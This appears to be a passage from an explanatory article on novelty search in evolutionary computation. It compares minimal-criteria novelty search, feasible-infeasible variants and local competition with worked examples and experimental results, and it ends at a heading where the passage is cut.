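# Coupling novelty to quality: do competence tests keep novelty-seeking search from rewarding trivial variety?

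## Why does a search for novelty need a test of quality?

Novelty search is an automated search method that selects candidates for behaving differently from those seen before, without rewarding progress towards a goal. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced it to evolutionary computation, which borrows variation and selection from biology to design things such as robot controllers and computer programs. Researchers use it when a direct search for the goal keeps getting stuck or when they want many different answers. For example, *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) treats automated failure discovery as a problem of diversity, because the tester wants to find distinct ways in which a system fails and a single critical case is not enough.

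It is easy for a search to find candidates that are merely different. A walking robot, for example, can fall over in a thousand new ways. Trivial variety consists of differences that raise a candidate's novelty but do not matter to the person who set up the search. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to keep it out by tying the reward for difference to some test of competence.

### Evolutionary search and deception

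An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. A candidate might be a small neural network that steers a simulated robot. The program runs each candidate on the task, computes a quality score (called "fitness" in the evolutionary literature), and replaces low scorers with copies of high scorers. It mutates the copies by changing a few numbers in the network or adding a connection. Most mutations do harm or nothing, but occasionally one raises the score. Over hundreds of generations, the population's scores rise. Designers can use this method without knowing how a good controller works, as long as they can define the score.

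But a mutation sometimes raises the score while taking the candidate further from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when following the score leads into such dead ends. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the everyday example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. Pulling looks like progress, but the wearer has to push the fingers further in before they can come out.

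The same thing happens in mazes. Suppose a robot's quality score is a constant minus the distance between its final position and the goal. Without obstacles, this score rises steadily as robots finish closer, and selection works. But if a cul-de-sac is separated from the goal only by a wall, robots that drive into it score well. The real route leads away from the goal at first, so a robot that starts along it scores worse than the ones in the dead end, and selection tends to remove it before its descendants get any further. The fault is in the score. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) points out that distance to the goal takes no account of walls.

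### How to measure novelty

Novelty search keeps mutation and selection but replaces the quality score with a novelty score. This score is based on a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers the designer chooses to record what a candidate did or is. For the maze robot, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of its final position. Two robots stuck in the same corner therefore count as alike, even if their routes and networks differ. The program also keeps an archive of earlier candidates, so that a behaviour that has died out of the population does not count as new when it comes back.

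The novelty score of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in the population and archive:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μᵢ is the ith-nearest neighbour of x, and dist is the designer's chosen measure of difference between descriptors. A high score means that few candidates have been near x. Suppose five robots finish at the following points, with k = 2, straight-line distance and an empty archive.

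| Robot | End point | Two nearest neighbours (distance) | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | B (3), C (4) | 3.5 |
| B | (3, 0) | A (3), D (4) | 3.5 |
| C | (0, 4) | D (3), A (4) | 3.5 |
| D | (3, 4) | C (3), B (4) | 3.5 |
| E | (9, 12) | D (10), C (12.04) | 11.0 |

Robot E scores highest, so the search favours it for reproduction. If the goal is at (3, 5), robot D has stopped one unit away from it but scores no more than A, which is almost six units away. A robot's score also changes as others finish near it. If a mutant of E finishes at (9, 11), E's nearest neighbours become that mutant, at distance 1, and D, at distance 10, and E's score drops from 11.0 to 5.5. If no wall blocked the way, a robot could then drive on to (18, 24) and score 15.4, more than any of the others.

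In the 2008 experiments k was 15, and a candidate entered the archive when its novelty score passed a threshold. The program lowered that threshold by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed with no additions, and raised it by 20% if more than four candidates were added in the same span. Other versions, such as the one in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014), store a random sample of past candidates. The archive can be fairly small, at least in a maze. When Lehman and Stanley capped it at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search solved their hard maze in all 40 runs. But in descriptor spaces of higher dimension, a search can cycle if its archive is too small, as *BR-NS* (2021) sets out to demonstrate.

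### Why novelty alone can solve a maze

The experiment that made novelty search well known compared selecting candidates by closeness to the goal, by novelty, and at random, with everything else fixed. Each run used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very small neural networks and adds nodes and connections through mutation. Each run could evaluate up to 250,000 candidates. A robot had 400 time steps to get through the maze and solved it if it finished within five units of the goal. In the medium maze, all 40 runs that selected by novelty and all 40 that selected by closeness found a solution, but the novelty runs needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for the closeness runs. With random selection, 21 of 40 runs succeeded.

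Lehman and Stanley compared selection methods in a hard maze, where every successful lineage has to pass through regions of much lower quality. Selection by closeness to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39. In this maze, selecting for quality therefore worked no better than selecting at random, and novelty search was not simply wandering at random.

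Part of the explanation is that an enclosed maze offers few ways to be different. Infinitely many networks lead a robot to the same end points, and the outer walls limit where those can be. Early robots count as novel by hitting different walls. Once the easily reached walls are no longer novel, only a robot that avoids walls ends up somewhere new, so selection for novelty gradually becomes selection for steering. NEAT helps because it tries simple networks before complex ones, and so finds orderly behaviour before chaotic behaviour. Selection for novelty also favours candidates that vary productively. In tests on a hard maze, a robotic arm and a toy problem, *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) found that novelty search maintained a high capacity to reach many different outcomes evenly, while selection by quality and random selection left that capacity lower and less steady.

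*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* argues that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is useful because the program can't sample that space directly. It can only alter networks and see what they do. The result also makes the method's limits easy to work out. If successful behaviours fill a share p of the space that candidates can reach, uniform sampling needs about 1/p tries to hit one, or about a hundred tries when p is 1%. If the reachable space becomes a hundred times larger and the successful part stays the same size, it needs about ten thousand.

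The maze result deserves some caution because the descriptor and the goal were both end points, so a search that covers the floor must eventually reach the goal. With two of the outer walls removed, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. The number of dimensions seems to matter less than one would expect. Lehman and Stanley also tried a descriptor of 400 numbers, which recorded the robot's position at 200 moments, and it did no significant harm in the enclosed maze. On this evidence, the danger is a space where candidates can easily reach new but useless places. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, a 2012 paper on evolution with a human in the loop, similarly reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

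Even with walls, novelty search is not guaranteed to reach a particular goal. Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes with shortest paths of between 10 and 100 steps and ran each method ten times on every maze, this time evolving small programs instead of networks. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than selection by closeness to the goal or at random. All three methods did worse as the paths got longer, and few mazes with paths above 80 steps were solved reliably by any of them. Novelty search declined similarly on other mazes in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, from 48 successful runs in the hard maze to 39 in a very hard one and 24 in an extremely hard one.

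Novelty search also does not specifically reward improving on a success. A two-legged robot that walks clumsily can earn as much novelty as one that walks well. In the 2011 experiments, novelty search did produce better walkers than selection by distance, averaging 4.04 metres in 15 seconds against 2.88, but it did so because falling over was no longer novel. This pressure towards walking well is weaker when a task allows endless new ways to fail.

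### Three different things called noise

People who complain that novelty search returns noise may have any of three problems in mind, and the remedies differ.

Incompetent variety consists of candidates that do nothing useful, such as the robots that fall over in new ways and most of the robots outside the walls of an open maze. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) attributes the problem to the selection rule. Novelty search cannot exploit the rewards it finds, so it may finish with solutions that earn very little. Yet some incompetent candidates are worth keeping for a while, because a maze robot that moves away from the goal may be the ancestor of one that reaches it. A strict test of competence would remove the ancestor and so prevent the descendant from appearing.

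Irrelevant variety consists of competent candidates that differ in ways nobody cares about. Lehman and Stanley foresaw this problem in their own maze. After a robot reaches the goal, the search can continue indefinitely, producing robots that navigate properly but stop in slightly different places. Each one performs a task, which is to reach the point where it stopped, but a human observer would find the collection dull.

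*QD-Rec* (2026) may offer a recent example of trivial variety. It describes a system that evolves recommendations and uses a language model to check whether each new one differs from its nearest neighbours. The archive kept growing throughout the run, but diversity, measured as average distance, changed little after roughly the first hundred evaluations. According to the paper, the likely reason is that new entries differed from their neighbours but still fell within the region the archive already spanned. Whether such entries are irrelevant depends on the user. The flat average distance does not prove that the additions were worthless, but it does show that a growing archive is poor evidence of growing variety.

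Evaluation noise is random variation in the measured quality or descriptor of the same candidate, and it can affect good and useless candidates alike. In a variation on the five-robot example, a new robot replaces E and normally finishes exactly where D does. Its nearest neighbours are D, at distance 0, and C, at distance 3, so its novelty score is 1.5. In one trial a wheel slips and the robot finishes at (9, 12). Its score rises to 11.0, about seven times its usual score, and it may enter the archive under a descriptor that it will never produce again. Noise can distort a quality score in the same way.

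Incompetent variety, irrelevant variety and evaluation noise are separate problems, and a guard against one can be useless against another. A walking test removes the robots that fall over, but two hundred robots that all walk well and differ by a centimetre would all pass. A bad walker can also pass on a lucky trial. It is therefore sensible to check any proposed guard against all three problems.

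### Ways of adding quality, and what the designer must still decide

The most direct remedy is to add the novelty and quality scores in a fixed proportion, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still defines "novelty-augmented optimization" that way. But in a sum, enough novelty makes up for having no quality at all, and where the quality score is deceptive, it pulls the population back towards the cul-de-sac.

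Other methods use the quality score in a more limited way. In minimal-criteria novelty search, a candidate that fails a minimal criterion cannot reproduce, however novel it is. Minimal criterion coevolution also uses a pass-or-fail criterion, but two evolving populations, such as mazes and the robots that run them, set it for each other. Novelty search with local competition ranks a candidate's quality only against candidates with similar descriptors, so a slow crawler competes with other crawlers and not with two-legged walkers. MAP-Elites divides the descriptor space into cells and keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell, called its elite. Local competition and MAP-Elites are both forms of quality-diversity search, which aims to find a set of candidates that differ from one another and are each good for their kind.

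All of these methods depend on human decisions, and each decision can go wrong. The designer must choose a descriptor, which determines what counts as a difference. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that this choice often requires prior knowledge of which features matter for the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the diversity a search achieves depends on the beliefs of the person who set it up. An unhelpful descriptor makes even the enclosed maze difficult. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

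The distance measure is another choice. The 2008 paper used the Euclidean distance between end points, and the 2011 article used its square. In the example above, squaring raises robot E's advantage over the other four from about threefold to almost tenfold, so outliers get far more offspring where selection depends on the size of the score. The number of neighbours must also be chosen. In the surprise-search experiments, 15 neighbours worked best in the medium and hard mazes and 10 in the extremely hard one.

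The quality score is the most uncomfortable choice, because designers usually turn to novelty search after a quality score has failed. In the hard maze, closeness to the goal was useless as a guide. It might still be good enough to distinguish a robot that moves from one that sits at the start, which is much easier than identifying the route. A competence test can use a cruder measure than a search for the goal needs, but how crude depends on the threshold. If every candidate passes, the result is plain novelty search again, with all its useless variety. If the threshold requires a finish close to the goal, robots in the cul-de-sac pass, while those that have started along the real route fail.

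## How does a pass-or-fail test restrict the search for novelty?

Minimal-criteria novelty search uses the ordinary novelty score but gives it to only some candidates. Lehman and Stanley proposed the method in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) to prune the behaviours a search has to explore.

### The algorithm

The designer first writes a minimal criterion, which can be anything the program is able to check, such as where a robot stopped, whether it fell over, or whether its quality score exceeds some number. In each round the program then does the following:

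1. It runs every candidate, records the descriptor and applies the criterion.
2. It gives each failing candidate a novelty score of zero and replaces its descriptor with a dummy value, so that its real behaviour does not count in the comparison.
3. It gives each passing candidate the usual novelty score.
4. It selects parents by that score alone.

Suppose the maze floor in the earlier five-robot example is 6 units square, with no outer walls, and a robot passes only if it stops on the floor. Robot E had by far the highest score, at 11.0, but it finished at (9, 12), outside the floor, so it now scores zero and leaves no offspring. Robots A to D keep their scores of 3.5, because E was not among the two nearest neighbours of any of them.

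Quality beyond what the criterion asks for earns nothing, so a robot that barely passes and one that passes easily compete on novelty alone.

A pass-or-fail test can greatly change what novelty search collects. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) compared three versions of novelty search for generating houses, one with no minimum quality and two with minimums of 0.1 and 0.2. The unrestricted version found about 181 novel houses on average, and the restricted versions found about 62 each. But the average quality in the unrestricted population was only 0.033, below even the lower minimum. The best house improved gradually in all three versions, so the minimum affected the collection as a whole much more than its best member.

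### The argument from biology

Evolutionary algorithms usually treat evolution as a climb towards higher fitness. Lehman and Stanley argue that this doesn't capture how nature produces complexity. Every successful organism has to meet the same minimal criterion, which is to survive long enough to reproduce, and a bacterium, an oak and a whale meet it in very different ways. On this view, natural evolution finds many ways of doing the same thing, and an algorithm that searches for new ways of meeting a fixed criterion models this process but speeds it up by rewarding new ways directly.

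The analogy is a reason to try the algorithm, but it is incomplete. Some organisms that reproduce leave more descendants than others, and natural selection acts on those differences. Reproducing is also direct proof of the ability to reproduce, whereas a designer's criterion usually stands in for some other competence, so a candidate may pass without having it.

### Two maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two mazes against novelty search alone and against selection by a quality score. The method found solutions more consistently than either.

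The first maze was not enclosed, and novelty search tends to get lost exploring the space outside such mazes. To pass, a robot had to finish within the maze's original bounds. This test partly replaced outer walls, but it was less restrictive because a robot could leave the maze, come back in and still pass.

The second maze had two goals, and a robot passed if it reached the first. This test removed all the variety among robots that failed. It was also so hard to pass that the search needed a seed, a starting candidate that could already reach the first goal.

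The main reservation about this result is that the people who chose both criteria already knew where the solution lay. In the first maze, they knew that the goal was inside the bounds, so they could exclude everything outside without excluding a solution. In the second, they knew that reaching the first goal was useful progress. Someone working on an unsolved problem may not know enough to choose such a criterion.

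### When nothing passes yet

If every candidate fails, they all score zero, and the program effectively chooses parents at random. How long this lasts depends partly on how rare passing candidates are.

In *Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius studied this problem using maps for a strategy game. Each map is a square grid of tiles, and each tile is passable ground, an obstacle, a player's base or a resource. A map is playable if open paths connect every base to all the other bases and all the resources, so that players can attack each other and collect what they need. Out of a million random maps of each size, about 30,000 small maps (8 by 8 tiles), 852 medium maps (12 by 12) and 10 large maps (16 by 16) were playable. A search that starts with 100 random maps therefore has about a 95% chance of having at least one playable map among them at the small size, 8% at the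 medium size and 0.1% at the large size.

The way the program makes new candidates also mattered. When it used crossover, which combines parts of two parent maps, with only a 1% chance of mutation, minimal-criteria novelty search found a playable large map within 100 generations in 7 of 50 runs. With mutation alone, which alters 5% to 20% of one parent's tiles, it found one in all 50 runs, after about 20 generations on average.

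Selection was equally blind in both cases, but children resemble their parents, and crossover mostly rearranges material already in the population. This can be worse than generating a new random map each time. On medium maps, 7 of the 50 crossover runs never found a playable map, although 10,000 random maps, roughly as many as each run examined, would contain eight or nine playable ones on average.

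Seeding gets the search past this stage. Liapis and colleagues tried it by adding one hand-made playable map to an otherwise random population. They measured diversity as the average share of tiles on which two playable maps differ. On large maps with crossover, seeding raised the final diversity of minimal-criteria novelty search from 0.176 to 0.274. With mutation alone, where the search already found playable maps without a seed, seeding lowered diversity from 0.540 to 0.490 and the number of playable maps in the final population from about 32 to 27. According to the paper, this was probably because the hand-made map was already crowded, so a mutation could easily block a path.

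A seed is not much use without a criterion to protect it. When ordinary novelty search was seeded with the same large map and used crossover, it finished with almost no playable maps, because its score gave them no advantage. Another option, used in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, is to start with a threshold that every candidate meets and raise it during the run.

### A separate population for the failures

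A second difficulty, which seeding does not remove, is that candidates that fail have almost no chance of reproducing once others pass. Researchers in constrained optimisation call this a death penalty, and some object that it throws away useful material. A map may be unlike anything found so far but unplayable because of a single misplaced obstacle. If unplayable maps separate the playable ones into islands in the space of possible maps, the search may never leave the island where it started.

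A milder penalty is the obvious alternative, but it is hard to decide where to apply it. The program could lower a failing candidate's novelty score, or it could change the distance between a passing candidate and a failing neighbour. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2013), in *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search*, avoided this choice by keeping passing and failing candidates in separate populations.

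In their feasible-infeasible novelty search, or FINS, playable maps compete on novelty, and the program looks for their neighbours only among playable maps. Unplayable maps compete on how close they are to being playable. The program tests every child and puts it in the playable or unplayable population, whichever population its parents came from. A playable child of unplayable parents can therefore bring something new into the playable population.

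The program needs a measure of how far a map is from passing. The version in *Constrained Novelty Search* is:

f = u_b / [B(B − 1)] + u_r / (R × B)

B and R are the numbers of bases and resources, u_b is the number of pairs of bases with no path between them, and u_r is the number of base-resource pairs with no path between them. A playable map has f = 0.

Suppose a map has two bases and four resources. If obstacles surround one resource, two of the eight base-resource pairs have no path, so f = 2/8 = 0.25. If a wall separates the bases and leaves all the resources on one side, one pair of bases and four base-resource pairs have no path, so f = 1/2 + 4/8 = 1. Both maps fail the criterion, so minimal-criteria novelty search would give both zero, whereas FINS favours the first map as a parent.

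A second version, feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS), selects for novelty in both populations. It keeps two archives and never compares playable maps with unplayable ones. Both versions also have an "offspring boost", which ensures that playable maps, once any exist, produce at least half of all children.

### What the second population achieved

Liapis and colleagues ran each method 50 times for 100 generations, with 100 maps in total, k = 20 and a random start. The results for large maps were as follows.

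| Method | Crossover: runs that found a playable map | Crossover: playable maps at the end | Crossover: diversity | Mutation: runs that found a playable map | Mutation: playable maps at the end | Mutation: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search alone | 34 | 0.1 | 0.000 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.000 |
| Minimal-criteria novelty search | 7 | 85.9 | 0.176 | 50 | 31.8 | 0.540 |
| FINS | 50 | 48.9 | 0.361 | 50 | 16.1 | 0.544 |
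| FI2NS | 30 | 44.1 | 0.293 | 50 | 15.2 | 0.523 |

With crossover, FINS was clearly the most reliable. It found a playable map in every run, after 8.5 generations on average. With mutation, FINS still found a playable map sooner than the other methods, but the three methods that used the criterion finished with similar diversity.

Whenever minimal-criteria novelty search found playable maps, it ended with the most of them, because nearly all its offspring came from them. These maps were often rather alike. On small maps with crossover, about 97 of its 100 final maps were playable, but pairs of them differed on average in only 26 of 64 tiles, compared with 30 for FINS and 33 for FI2NS.

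The choice between FINS and FI2NS depends on whether closeness to passing is a good guide. FINS directs failing maps towards the nearest border with the playable region, so they may all arrive at the same part of it. FI2NS spreads them out and can reach isolated playable regions farther away. On medium maps with crossover, diversity was 0.481 for FI2NS and 0.418 for FINS. On large maps, where playable maps are much rarer, 20 of the FI2NS runs never found one. FINS in effect reintroduces a quality score for failing candidates, and that score could be deceptive in another problem.

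Some of the benefit also came from the offspring boost. Without it, FINS on large maps with mutation ended with fewer than three playable maps and a diversity of 0.410, well below the 0.540 of minimal-criteria novelty search. With crossover, FINS without the boost reached a diversity of 0.239, which was above the 0.176 of minimal-criteria novelty search but well below the 0.361 FINS reached with the boost. Keeping failed candidates seems to help most when the passing candidates also get enough offspring.

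FINS and FI2NS each produced significantly more diversity than minimal-criteria novelty search in 28 of 42 comparisons, which covered different map sizes, population sizes, starting populations and ways of making children. Most of the exceptions had total populations of 20 or 50. With 20 maps and mutation alone, minimal-criteria novelty search produced significantly more diversity than the two-population methods, probably because dividing such a small population leaves too few playable maps to explore with.

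All these diversity figures come from comparing maps tile by tile. Liapis and colleagues point out that a map and its mirror image play identically but can count as very different on this measure. The measure also favours mutation, which scatters changes across a map whether or not they affect how the game plays. The experiments are therefore better evidence about visual variety than about variety in play.

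The researchers wanted visual variety for Sentient Sketchbook, a tool that suggests alternatives while a person draws a game map. It starts from mutated copies of the user's sketch and runs FINS for only a few generations, because suggestions have to appear almost immediately. The suggestions are always playable, even if the sketch is not. In an earlier trial, users from the games industry preferred novel suggestions to those optimised for a goal when they were at an early stage and short of ideas. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) applies FINS to generated spaceships.

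A second population could also help with walking robots. Liapis and colleagues describe work on four-legged robots in which the simulation stops when a robot's torso drops below a set height, and the robot receives a novelty score of zero. They suggest keeping the robots that fall in a separate population and favouring those that stay up longer or get up again.

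## What changes when candidates compete only with similar ones?

Novelty search with local competition ranks each candidate's quality against that of the candidates most like it, whereas a minimal criterion only passes or fails a candidate. Lehman and Stanley (2011) introduced the method in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* to get many kinds of working virtual creature from a single run. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) still names it as one of the main quality-diversity algorithms.

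### Two scores without an exchange rate

To compute a candidate's novelty score, the program finds its nearest neighbours in descriptor space. Local competition uses the same neighbours for a second score, the number of them that have a lower quality score than the candidate. With 15 neighbours, a creature that travels two metres gets the maximum score of 15 if all its neighbours travel less, even if a creature with a quite different body travels ten.

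The program then has to choose parents by two scores at once. Pareto ranking lets it do this without anyone deciding how much novelty one beaten neighbour is worth, which adding the scores would require. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The undominated candidates form the first front. The program sets them aside, forms the second front from the undominated candidates among the rest, and continues until it has ranked them all. Candidates on earlier fronts have a better chance of becoming parents.

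Suppose the program has to rank these three creatures, each of which has 15 neighbours in a larger population.

| Creature | Distance travelled | Novelty score | Neighbours beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium four-legged walker | 10 m | 0.4 | 12 |
| Tall one-legged hopper | 2 m | 0.3 | 15 |
| Heavy block that cannot move | 0 m | 2.0 | 0 |

The walker is more novel than the hopper, but the hopper beats more of its neighbours, so neither dominates the other. The block beats none of its neighbours, but it is the most novel of the three because it is far from every other body. Neither the walker nor the hopper can therefore dominate it, and all three creatures are on the first front. The hopper still has to beat enough neighbours to stay there. If it beat only 10, the walker would be better on both scores and would dominate it.

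If the program uses the distance travelled instead of the number of neighbours beaten, all creatures compete with each other. The walker is more novel than the hopper and travels farther, so it dominates the hopper. The block stays on the first front, but the hopper drops to the second even though it outperforms every creature of similar build. Its line may die out before anyone learns how well a tall creature can move.

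Novelty search with local competition therefore sets no minimum quality. Barring ties, the most novel candidate in the population is always undominated, even if it does nothing. A minimal criterion of moving half a metre would give the block a score of zero.

The first front has limited room for such candidates. The local competition score has only 16 possible values, and of two candidates with the same value, the more novel one dominates. If no two candidates tie on both novelty and local competition, the first front can hold at most 16 candidates, and at most one of them can have beaten no neighbours. But a high local competition score does not prove competence, because a creature that moves forward only a centimetre scores 15 if its neighbours are all motionless blocks.

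### The virtual creatures

Earlier programs that evolved bodies and controllers together, including Sims's virtual creatures, tended to finish each run with a single body plan. Novelty search was an obvious remedy, but a creature can have a new body without moving at all, whereas a robot in the enclosed maze has to steer to reach a new end point, and an arbitrary body almost never works. Lehman and Stanley described each creature by its height, mass and number of active joints, none of which measured how well it moved.

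Each genome specified a creature's body parts and joints and the neural network that drove them. The program placed the creature in a three-dimensional physics simulation and scored its quality by the distance it travelled. Heights ranged up to 1.5 metres, masses up to 3 kilograms and active joints from one to four. The program rescaled all three to a range of 0 to 3 so that no single measure outweighed the others. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted 500 generations.

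Lehman and Stanley selected creatures in four ways: by quality alone, by novelty alone, by novelty with global competition, and by novelty with local competition. They ran each set-up 15 times. Every set-up also rewarded creatures whose genomes had an uncommon number of body-part nodes. A new part often makes a creature worse at first, and this extra objective gave new parts time to become useful.

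Novelty alone spread creatures through the space of bodies about as widely as local competition did. Lehman and Stanley measured this by laying a regular grid over the space and adding up the distances from each grid point to the nearest creature in the final population. The two set-ups did not differ significantly, and both did better than the other two. But typical runs of novelty alone contained no working creatures.

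Global competition found the fastest creatures. Local competition and quality alone produced slower ones, with no significant difference between them, and novelty alone came last. Typical runs of global competition settled on one body plan, though the novelty score produced that plan in more sizes than quality alone did. A typical run of local competition kept worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures in the same population. One final population included a very tall hopper, a short and heavy crab-like creature, a four-legged one that swung a large growth on its back to gain momentum, and another that balanced with a tail.

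These descriptions are of typical runs, so Lehman and Stanley also measured how well each set-up used the different kinds of body. They divided the space of bodies into equal bins and recorded the best distance in each. These distances differed between bins by several orders of magnitude, because some bodies, such as very tall, very light ones, are hard to make effective. A plain average would mostly reflect the few bins where movement is easy, so they divided the logarithm of each bin's best distance by the logarithm of the best distance that any run of any set-up had achieved there.

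A run's niche exploitation is its average score over all bins, where its score in each bin is the log of the value it reached divided by the log of the record. For example, if the records in two bins are 1,000 and 10 units and a run reaches 100 and 10, it scores log 100 / log 1,000 = 0.67 and log 10 / log 10 = 1, which average 0.83. Local competition had significantly higher niche exploitation than each of the other set-ups.

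This supports the method, but the measure gives a lot of credit for weak results. In the example, a creature that travels a tenth of the record distance earns two-thirds of the credit. The records are also only the best results from these runs, so if every set-up neglected a kind of body, its record is easy to match. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of local competition, because the local-competition set-up also applied the reward for uncommon genomes locally, while the others applied it to the whole population.

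The method produced many working creatures even though it set no minimum for performance. A likely reason is that the space of possible bodies was small. Once creatures occupy most of that space, no new body is very novel, and most candidates can advance only by travelling farther than creatures with similar bodies. In an unlimited space, like the maze with missing outer walls, a search could go on finding remote and useless candidates for much longer.

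### The case for keeping slower creatures

Lehman and Stanley begin their argument for local ranking with an example from nature. Bacteria reproduce far faster than bears but do not drive them out, because the two hardly compete. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm would make them compete, and the bears would lose.

A second argument is that the body that travels farthest may owe its success to how the physics engine was written. Four legs may be best in one engine and a worm-like body in another. We may then learn little from a global winner except the quirks of its engine. Lehman and Stanley find it more interesting to see evolution make good use of many kinds of body.

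This is convincing if the aim is variety, as it is in artificial life, but less so for an engineer who has to build one fast robot. Lehman and Stanley accept that what counts as interesting is subjective, and that peak performance suffers. The population has a fixed size, so the search can't use a place held by a tall hopper to improve its fastest creatures.

The analogy with nature is also imperfect, because the experiment's designer fixed the niche dimensions in advance. In nature, a niche is a way of life, and new ones keep appearing as organisms make use of each other, as when an animal's stomach becomes a niche for other organisms. In the experiment, two creatures of similar height, mass and joint count competed even if they moved in completely different ways. This matters for trivial variety because the descriptor determines which differences local competition protects.

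### Local ranking with a misleading quality score

The quality score in the creature experiment was a reasonable guide to what the designers wanted. In *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018) instead tested local competition with the deceptive score from the maze experiments, closeness to the goal. A robot's local competition score was the number of its neighbours that finished farther from the goal. They ran each method 50 times on each of 60 generated mazes, with a population of 250 and up to 600 generations.

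Novelty search with local competition solved a maze in 400 of its 3,000 runs, compared with 149 for novelty search alone. It succeeded more often than novelty search in 50 of the mazes and less often in one. Selection by closeness to the goal alone had failed in all 50 of its trial runs on each maze. Closeness was therefore useful for ranking similar robots, even though it was useless for ranking the whole population. Under local competition, a robot in a dead end near the goal competes mainly with others in the same dead end, so its closeness does not put a robot that has started along the real route at a disadvantage.

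The size of the advantage is uncertain because of how Gravina and colleagues chose the mazes. They generated more than 800 and kept only those that selection by closeness never solved and local competition solved at least once in 50 runs. Novelty search did not have to solve any of them. This rule favoured local competition in the comparison because it excluded every maze that novelty search could solve and local competition could not.

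### A walking repertoire

Local competition can also produce many skills for one robot instead of many bodies. Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Behavioral Repertoire Learning in Robotics*, used it to find a collection of gaits for a simulated six-legged robot. A search for fast straight walking usually discards gaits that turn, although a robot needs them to reach places that aren't straight ahead. Cully and Mouret kept them by using the robot's position after three seconds as the descriptor.

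The quality score measured how closely the robot's final orientation matched the direction of the circular path to its end point, because a planner can easily add another gait when the robot ends up facing along that path. Each gait had 24 parameters with five possible values each, which makes about 6 × 10¹⁶ combinations. The program compared each gait with its 15 nearest neighbours and ran for 10,000 generations with a population of 100. Cully and Mouret repeated this 40 times.

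After 100,000 evaluations, points in the main area around the robot were typically about 3 centimetres from the nearest end point in the collection, and the median orientation error was below 5 degrees. After a million, the distance was about 2 centimetres and the error was below 1.7 degrees. Cully and Mouret also evolved gaits separately for 100 target points. Keeping the gait that ended nearest each target gave a distance of about 3 centimetres and an orientation error above 15 degrees. Keeping the best-oriented gait within 10 centimetres of each target gave an error half a degree lower than the collection's, but a distance of more than 4 centimetres. Cully and Mouret estimate that their method was at least five times faster than learning the gaits one by one.

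These results depended on a change to the archive. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that novelty search with local competition lets its archive grow freely, whereas MAP-Elites uses a fixed grid. In the original version of local competition, the archive keeps the first candidate found in each place, even if a better one is found later. Cully and Mouret instead replaced the nearest archived gait whenever a new one scored higher on quality.

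Cully and Mouret compared this rule with the original method in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013). The original method's archive had large orientation errors that hardly changed during the run, and it closely resembled the archive from novelty search alone. Its living population did better than its archive but covered the floor unevenly. They suggest that an archive of poor gaits makes local competition too easy. Most new gaits would beat their archived neighbours and get similar competition scores, so novelty would determine which ones reproduce.

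Archives built with the replacement rule did not reach as far from the robot as the original ones, possibly because a better-oriented gait sometimes replaced one at the edge of the explored area and moved the edge inwards. Pressure for quality can therefore reduce exploration even when competition is local.

The same paper applied the method to a physical robot. The program evolved gaits in simulation and tested one on the robot every 50 generations, 60 in all, to learn which simulated gaits were likely to work in reality. After about two and a half hours, it had collected a median of 375 gaits across five runs. Cully and Mouret then tested 30 gaits from each collection, choosing those they expected to transfer best, and the real and simulated end points differed by a median of 13.5 centimetres. They estimate that 100 to 150 gaits in a typical collection were usable, less than half. The hardest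 regions to reach had the fewest gaits, so a poor gait could keep its place there because it had few good neighbours to compete with. Gaits in these regions had the worst orientations, and many exploited errors in the simulator.

### Counting only better candidates

*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) combines novelty and local competition in one score, a candidate's mean distance to the k nearest candidates of higher quality. A candidate can raise this score by moving away from better candidates or by overtaking them. The best candidate's score is infinite, so it always survives. The designer no longer has to choose a minimum distance between archived candidates, which is hard to set because the right value varies between tasks.

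On three simulated walking tasks with ten runs each, the method had significantly better coverage and total quality than one that keeps an archive with a fixed minimum distance between entries. But it doesn't set a minimum quality either. In the three-creature example, the walker and the hopper are both better than the block but far away from it, so the block gets a high score for standing still.

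## Does MAP-Elites keep only good solutions?

MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell of the descriptor space, even if that candidate is bad. For example, if the only heavy creature found so far can't move, it stays on the map until the search finds a heavy creature that can. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presented the algorithm as a simpler relative of novelty search with local competition. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) describes it as the most popular quality-diversity algorithm.

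### The algorithm

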